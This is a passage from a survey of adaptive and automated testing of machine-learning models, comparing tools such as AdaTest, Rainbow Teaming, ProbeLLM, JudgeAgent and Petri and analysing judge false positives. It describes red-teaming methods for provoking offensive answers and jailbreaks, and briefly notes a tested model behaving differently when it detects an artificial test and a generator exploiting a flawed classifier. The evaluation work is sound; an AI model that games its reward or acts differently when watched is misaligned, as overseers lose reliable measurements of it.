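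This comparison isolates the value of feedback much better than a comparison with another tool would, because both sessions used the same people, pictures, search network and interface. Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, a program that automatically groups a network's errors and describes each group in words. On new images that matched the descriptions, a leading classifier failed 28% of the time on AdaVision's topics and 7% to 9% of the time on Domino's. But no person guided Domino, and it drew its groups from a much smaller set of images, so the difference is weak evidence about the value of feedback.

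Even the comparison within one tool combines several effects, because the version without feedback also lacked the sorting and GPT-3's topic suggestions. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the search. One of the researchers labelled the first 100 pictures from each method on 12 topics, and the search that used earlier failures did better once it had found a few.

In their repair experiment, the team made a comparison that the earlier studies of retrained image networks lacked. They retrained the classifier on 600 images from topics where it often failed, and separately on 600 ordinary images of the same objects. Accuracy on new images from the difficult topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2% with the images from those topics and to 82.5% with the ordinary ones, so about half of the gain came from having more pictures. Accuracy on the standard test set stayed at about 88% either way. The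 team did not search the repaired network for new failures.

### What people add, and where they hold the method back

People can recognize invalid tests, which an automatic search may treat as failures, and judge which failures matter. Gao and colleagues asked people testing captions to look for errors that would seriously mislead a visually impaired person in a kitchen or a school. Domino works without this human judgement, and between a third and three fifths of its descriptions, including "a photo of skiing at sandal", were nonsense or didn't mention the object in question.

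However, people may think of only a narrow range of tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to find translations that got a person's gender wrong. Working alone, the speaker wrote sentences about family members and professions, using 15 subjects and 11 predicates, and found 4 failures. With AdaTest, the same speaker used 30 subjects and 27 predicates and found 32 failures. People also judge badly on behalf of others. In the study of political statements, independent raters from the relevant side accepted tests about half as often when the writer was only pretending to share their views.

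AdaTest doesn't remove this limit, because people still choose most of the topics. A topic that nobody thinks of is like the pocket of failures at 50 m in the braking example. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) add that users couldn't easily steer GPT-3 towards their own ideas, and that its suggestions were likely to lack variety. Their extended version, AdaTest++, lets users ask for tests in plain words and offers request templates based on how six experts worked. One expert asked for clearly positive sentences, found no failures, and then asked for slightly positive ones. Industry practitioners who used AdaTest++ found failures on 26 topics in two commercial models, but that count doesn't show how many they would have found with the original tool.

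*PersonaTeaming* (2026) studied people trying to provoke harmful answers from generative AI, using software that rewrites their prompts from the viewpoint of an invented persona. Participants found its suggestions more natural than those of RainbowTeaming, an automated method that varies prompts by fixed categories. The suggestions helped even when they weren't entirely realistic. All the participants altered them, which led to successful attacks. Developing a suggested prompt further looked more productive than inventing more personas. The sample was small and the preference for personas comes from interviews, so this is only tentative evidence for combining human and automated attacks.

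People sometimes disagree about the right answer to a test. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl also cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several inference datasets. Searching for difficult tests makes this worse. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models left more of the questions on which the original labellers had disagreed. AdaTest++ lets users mark a result as "Not Sure" and puts it in a separate folder, so they can return to it once they have a clearer idea of what the model should do.

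Kiela and colleagues report that a checked example for Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for two older datasets. They argue that the harder tests may stay useful for longer, but they also expect the price to rise as models improve. In round 3, an attempt on a Wikipedia passage took about 45 seconds. If a model erred on only one attempt in 1,000, a person working at that speed would need more than 12 hours on average to find one error, which would make fully automated loops much more attractive.

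## Automated search for failures of language models, since 2022

If a person needs 12 hours to find one error, it makes sense to have a second language model write the tests. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. *Red teaming* means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and also used Gopher to write the questions. The oracle was a smaller model that estimated the probability $r$ that a reply was offensive.

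The simplest version used no feedback. Gopher continued a list of questions to ask someone, the team put 500,000 of these questions to the chatbot, and the oracle flagged 3.7% of the replies. The team then tried three ways of using the results to write harder questions:

- They put five of the earlier questions at the start of the list for Gopher to continue. They chose each one with a probability proportional to $e^{10r}$, so a question with $r = 0.9$ was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with $r = 0.1$.
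- They trained Gopher further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- They used reinforcement learning, starting from the further-trained Gopher and rewarding it with $-\log(1 - r)$ for each new question. The reward is 0.1 for $r = 0.1$, 2.3 for $r = 0.9$ and 4.6 for $r = 0.99$.

The first two methods each use one batch of test results once. Only reinforcement learning forms a continuing loop, because each batch of results changes the model that writes the next test cases.

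### More failures, less variety

Reinforcement learning raised the share of offensive replies from 3.7% to over 40%, but the generator kept repeating one idea that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent this by penalizing the generator for moving too far from its original way of writing. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier study, and drew offensive replies about as often. Putting examples in the list raised the failure rate with little loss of variety. Further training had a similar effect on the failure rate but reduced variety more.

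The team measured variety by how much wording each question shared with its closest match among 1,000 others. This measure detects repeated phrases, but differently worded questions can still expose the same fault.

A thousand questions from the simplest version produce about 37 failures of many kinds, while a thousand from reinforcement learning produce over 400, most of them probably variations on one idea. An engineer may learn more about what is wrong with the chatbot from the 37, but the 400 would be more useful for fixing that one weakness.

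The automated methods also found failures that the human attackers were less likely to find. About 36% of the human-written questions were offensive themselves, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest version and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore learn more from the automated questions about how the chatbot responds to people who ask politely.

### One best test for each kind

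Samvelyan and colleagues made variety part of the search in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). Their method keeps an archive, a table with a row for each topic and a column for each style of question, and stores the best test found so far in each cell. To create a new test, the method takes a stored one, picks a cell, and has a language model rewrite the test to fit that cell's topic and style. A judge model then compares the system's replies to the new test and to the test already in the cell. If the reply to the new test is worse, the new test replaces the old one.

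Each cell in an archive like this holds only one test, so a generator can't improve its results by producing hundreds of questions about being invisible. The search still uses earlier results, because a test that works in one cell can be the starting point for a test in another.

The archive preserves only the kinds of variety that its rows and columns describe. If a tester of the braking car uses rows for the car's speed and columns for the light, the search could fill every cell with a pedestrian who steps out at 20 m and never try 51 m. Adding a column for each range of distances would solve this, but the tester would need to know in advance that distance matters.

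### Dividing a budget between new topics and known failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for wrong answers instead of offensive ones. The tool uses earlier results to set how much of its budget goes to new topics. It is based on Monte Carlo tree search, which Lee and colleagues used to test aircraft collision avoidance. Each node in ProbeLLM's search is a complete question, rather than a moment in a simulated flight as in theirs.

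ProbeLLM keeps two trees. In the first, a language model, usually GPT-5.2, writes questions on topics that the search has not covered. ProbeLLM groups the earlier questions by similarity, shows GPT-5.2 a typical question from each group, and asks for a different one. In the second tree, GPT-5.2 makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a number. For example, if the model being tested miscounts the days between two dates, new questions in the second tree use other dates, while a new question in the first might be about chemistry.

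The selection formula from the aircraft search determines both the tree and the question to build on, with an error rate in place of the average reward. A question's error rate is how often the tested model wrongly answered new questions built on that question or its descendants. The search therefore returns to questions that have often led to errors and to those it has rarely used.

GPT-5.2 works out a reference answer for each new question, running Python code for calculations and searching the web for facts. It then judges the tested model's answer against this reference.

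Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with ProbeLLM, starting from questions in five existing benchmarks. ProbeLLM was limited to 100 new questions per benchmark, or 500 per model. Each question cost less than 10 cents on average, so testing one model cost less than $50. The average share of wrong answers ranged from 37% for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

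The team compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods, using Llama 3.1 8B as the system under test and GPT-5.2 as the generator each time. AutoDetect looks for patterns in the wrong answers and writes three harder questions for each pattern. PAIR rewrites one question repeatedly, guided by the model's last answer and its score. The percentages of questions that the model got wrong were:

| Source of the starting questions | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
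|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 45 | 35 | 75 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46 | 38 | 90 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67 | 46 | 86 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38 | 44 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56 | 40 | 78 |

ProbeLLM does much better than AutoDetect and PAIR on every benchmark, but the table doesn't show why. All three methods use earlier results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback. AutoDetect and PAIR stopped after at most three rounds, and PAIR's purpose is to get around a model's safety rules. Huang and colleagues call the comparison a point of reference.

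Their other experiments give some indirect evidence. On four of the five benchmarks, questions deeper in the trees, which build on more earlier results, produced more errors. A useful search would have this effect, but repeatedly rewriting questions might also make them harder without any feedback. The team found no relation between the error rate and the share of the budget spent on new topics. They conclude that dividing the budget adaptively is important, but this result could also mean that the division hardly matters. Testing a version that picks the tree and the starting question at random would help settle this.

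### Giving each weakness a name

ProbeLLM groups similar failures, because a list of 400 wrong answers is hard to use. GPT-5.2 describes how each answer went wrong, and an embedding model turns the question and this description into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the failures whose numbers are close together. To name a group, a language model reads a few typical failures and several from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help to show where a weakness stops, like the boundary pairs from the underwater vehicle tests.

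For Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 failures from ProbeLLM fell into 19 groups, while about 240 failures from the original benchmarks fell into 4. Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that ProbeLLM finds more varied weaknesses. It is at least evidence of more varied topics, because one of ProbeLLM's two search trees is designed to move to new topics and the grouping uses the text of the question. One group for GPT-5.2 concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a spectroscopy method. An engineer can learn from this group what the model gets wrong, but not why. Two groups on different subjects might have a common cause, such as arithmetic errors.

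Between 32% and 51% of failures didn't fit any group in the five models for which the team reports this. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 37%, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR.

People seem to find the groups coherent. Huang and colleagues showed five annotators sets of five failures, four from one group and one from another, and they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. The annotators also rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness.

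### Unsupported statements about meetings

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure of what feedback adds. The researchers, from Microsoft, studied meeting assistants, which answer questions about a transcript, such as who proposed an idea or what the group decided. They looked for answers that the transcript doesn't support or that leave out something important.

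In each round, a planner picks ten kinds of question to try, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. It can try a new kind, repeat a productive kind on another part of the transcript, or drop a kind that stops producing failures. The planner sees the earlier results but not the transcript, so striking details don't influence its choices. A generator that sees the transcript then writes questions a participant might naturally ask. Another check rejects questions that the transcript can't answer, that ask for opinions or that sound like exam questions, and a filter removes near-duplicates.

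After the assistant answers, a judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The judge's input includes only the transcript, the question and the answer, not the kind of failure the planner was targeting. GPT-5.2 fills every role except the assistant's. A run lasts 20 rounds, or up to 200 questions.

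Khairy and colleagues ran six versions of the search on five transcripts, three times each, with a GPT-5.2 chat model as the assistant:

| Version of the search | Questions that exposed a failure | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.1% | 35 min |
| Results after every question instead of every ten | 6.5% | 153 min |
| No map of which kinds of question the search has tried | 6.2% | 33 min |
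| Judge scores faithfulness only | 5.2% | 34 min |
| All 200 questions written in advance | 4.5% | 6 min |
| Kinds of question chosen at random | 2.9% | 15 min |

The paper's main claim, that adaptive search finds 2.5 times as many failures, compares the first row with the last. This overstates the benefit of feedback, because random choice is a weak alternative. When GPT-5.2 wrote all the questions in advance, without feedback, the kinds it chose exposed failures 4.5% of the time. The complete search found 1.6 times as many failures as that version, which is still a clear improvement. It found no more failures than the random search in the first round but 3.5 times as many by round 15, which suggests that it learned.

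Whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on what limits the tester. Assuming every run used all 200 questions, the complete search found about 14 failures in 35 minutes and the prepared list found 9 in 6 minutes, so the list found failures more than three times as fast. However, the complete search used 46% fewer tokens per failure, and the failures it found were more serious.

Reporting results after every question was no better than reporting them after every ten, and took more than four times as long. A tester can therefore run questions in parallel without losing much of the benefit of feedback.

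The map of kinds of question made little difference, possibly because of its scoring formula. Each kind's score is its failure rate (counting near misses as half a failure) plus $\sqrt{\ln N / k}$, where $N$ is the number of questions so far and $k$ is the number of that kind. After 100 questions, a kind that failed 4 times in 20 scores 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68, while a kind that passed all 3 of its tests scores 1.24. In a run of 200 questions, the second term can't fall below 0.16, while the overall failure rate is about 0.07. The score therefore mostly identifies the least-tested kinds, which the planner could see from the counts alone.

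The version that judged only faithfulness found fewer failures partly because it counted fewer kinds of problems as failures, so that row doesn't measure how well the search chose its questions.

### Which model fails most

Separate searches on 20 transcripts found failures in 5.2% of questions for the GPT-5.2 chat model, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The most common failure was turning a vague remark into a confident claim, which made up 27% of failures. Inventing exact numbers or complete lists made up 17%, and attributing a statement to the wrong speaker made up 16%.

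The team then tested two more models on all 1,047 failing questions and compared the five. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 48% and GPT-4.1 on 59%, but a third of the questions were in the set because GPT-4.1 had failed on them, which made the comparison unfair. The totals match the team's other figures only if all of those questions count against GPT-4.1. On the questions found through the other two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 did better than DeepSeek, failing on about 38% compared with about 47%. Critics found the same unfairness in tests that people wrote against one model.

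All five models failed about 12% of the questions. These questions depend less on any one model's weaknesses, and Khairy and colleagues recommend them as a lasting test set. The set would also include any questions for which the judge misread the transcript, since the judge would probably mark down every correct answer.

### Interviews that adapt to the answers

Some methods adapt within a single session. JudgeAgent, from Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), first asks a batch of three questions from an existing benchmark, then up to three rounds of follow-up questions. GPT-4.1 writes the follow-up questions by tracing links between related concepts in a collection of reference texts, so a question about an abdominal injury can lead to one about the spleen.

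JudgeAgent sets the difficulty of the next question from the model's earlier answers. A correct answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one, and a wrong answer earns nothing. JudgeAgent divides the total by the number of questions so far. The next question is easy if this average is 0.5 or less, hard if it is above 1, and medium otherwise. Suppose a model gets two of three medium questions right. Its average is 3/3 = 1, so the next question is medium. If the model answers it correctly, the average rises to 4.5/4 = 1.125 and the next question is hard. If the model gets that one wrong, the average falls to 4.5/5 = 0.9 and the next question is medium again.

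JudgeAgent resembles the computerized adaptive testing in the first section, but it writes new questions instead of picking them from a bank. That makes it harder for a model to do well by having seen the test before. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the questions and answers of a medical benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark rose from 62% to 83%, but its score on JudgeAgent's first follow-up questions fell from 70% to 66%.

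The team didn't count how many weaknesses JudgeAgent found. Instead, GPT-4.1 wrote advice for each model based on its answers, and the team measured how much the advice improved the model's score on the original medical questions:

| Model tested | No advice | Advice from JudgeAgent | Advice with fixed difficulty | Advice with no follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Flash | 80.1% | 92.8% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
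| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 92.4% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3 | 91.7% | 96.4% | 95.9% | 93.0% |

In the paper's pseudo-code, earlier answers affect only the difficulty of the next question, so the version with fixed difficulty shows roughly what JudgeAgent would do without feedback. Feedback added 3 percentage points for the weakest model but only about half a point for the other two. Asking follow-up questions at all made a much larger difference.

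The scores are also only an indirect measure of how well JudgeAgent finds weaknesses, because good advice could help a model even if the diagnosis were poor. To check that the advice wasn't simply revealing the answers, Shi and colleagues gave models advice written for other questions on related subjects, and most of the improvement remained.

### Auditors that hold a conversation

Some failures appear only after several exchanges, so a tester who sends only single questions would miss them. When Perez and colleagues had Gopher hold whole conversations with the chatbot, they found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely.

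Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, automates such conversations. A person writes a few sentences describing a situation to investigate. A language model called the auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools that the model under test tries to use. The auditor reads each reply before deciding what to do next. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, as the aircraft search did with flights. A judge model then scores the transcript for several kinds of worrying behaviour, such as deception.

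Petri uses feedback within a conversation, but one conversation doesn't normally influence the next. A researcher has to read the results and write new descriptions before the next round. Because the auditor generates the surroundings, the model under test may detect that the situation is artificial and behave differently. The second version of Petri, from early 2026, added measures to make the situations more realistic.

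### When the test is wrong

All of these methods rely on a model, the judge, to classify tests as failures. When real failures are rare, even a good judge can report mostly false ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tests are true failures. A judge that catches 90% of them finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 passes, it adds 49 false failures, so only 18 of the 67 reported failures, or 27%, are real.

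A search that rewards flagged failures then builds new tests from all 67 flagged ones. Suppose it writes ten variants of each. Half of the 180 variants of real failures also fail, and the judge catches 81 of these 90. A false alarm may be easier to repeat, because it may depend only on a phrase that the judge misreads. If the judge wrongly flags 80% of the 490 variants of false alarms, that adds 392 false failures. The judge now flags about 480 of 670 tests, and only 17% of these are real failures. The reported failure rate has risen from 7% to over 70%, so the search appears very successful. If engineers then repair the real failures, only false ones will remain.

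The reward used by Perez and colleagues increases this risk because it keeps rising with the oracle's confidence that a reply is offensive. A generator can therefore earn it by finding replies that the oracle misclassifies as offensive. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and advise using a flawed one only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to check. Lowering the oracle's threshold would catch more real failures but also produce more false positives.

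### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer can also produce a wrong result, even when the judge correctly compares the model's answer with it. Huang and colleagues asked their five annotators to check samples of ProbeLLM's output. The annotators judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They agreed with the judge in every case on whether an answer matched its reference, so most false failures probably come from the questions and references.

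An error rate of 6.4% in the reference answers matters more for strong models than for weak ones. If a model answers correctly and the reference answer is wrong, ProbeLLM records a failure. GPT-5.2 failed on 29% of ProbeLLM's questions on average. If 6.4% of all the questions had wrong reference answers and GPT-5.2 answered those correctly, they would make up 22% of its reported failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had a failure rate of 80%, they could make up at most 8%.

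The choice of generator may have an even larger effect. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31% of the questions wrong on average. When they used Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, its error rate was 56%, and on programming questions it was 71% instead of 20%. The other three models tested also did worse on Llama's questions. Huang and colleagues take these results as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different generators. But a weaker model is unlikely to write questions that are so much harder. It seems more likely that Llama wrote more questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers, and that many of the extra failures are false.

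### Answers near the line

Khairy and colleagues have no reference answers, so their judge has to compare each answer with a long transcript. They tested it on 90 answers from meetings not used to develop it. It caught 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures, according to ratings from another company's model. The researchers checked these ratings against the transcripts.

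The 85% doesn't apply to the search, because failures were common among the 90 answers: a third were deliberately spoiled and another third came from a weak model with a length limit. Suppose the judge catches 81% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. If half of 1,000 answers are bad, it flags 405 real failures and 10 false ones, so 98% of the flagged answers are real failures. If 3% are bad, it flags 24 real failures and 19 false ones, so only 56% are real. Only a check of failures from the search could show how many were false.

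Many of those failures are also borderline. Of the failures found in the GPT-5.2 chat model, 73% had a lowest score of 3, one point short of a pass. In the test on 90 answers, the judge's scores were within one point of the expected ones about 95% of the time. That is good agreement for a five-point scale, but a one-point error is enough to turn a pass into one of these failures. Careful people could also disagree about the most common kind of failure, overconfidence about a vague remark.

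The judge also misses some real failures. The team took 239 good answers and inserted one factual error in each. The judge marked down 98% of the answers that named the wrong speaker but only 79% of those with a changed number. A search guided by this judge would underestimate how often questions about numbers expose failures, and would generate fewer such questions.

### Checking before the loop continues

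The most direct protection is to confirm a failure before it can influence the next test. AdaTest has a person accept each test, which is slow but keeps false alarms from influencing later tests. In the example with 1,000 tests, a person would need to read only the 67 that the judge flagged.

A cheaper option is to use a second language model as a judge. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 16 of the 18 real failures and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones. The improvement would be smaller in practice because two language models often make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same company.

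Neither check finds the two failures that the first judge missed. They are among 933 tests marked as passes, and a person who reads a random 100 of them has only about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the failures.
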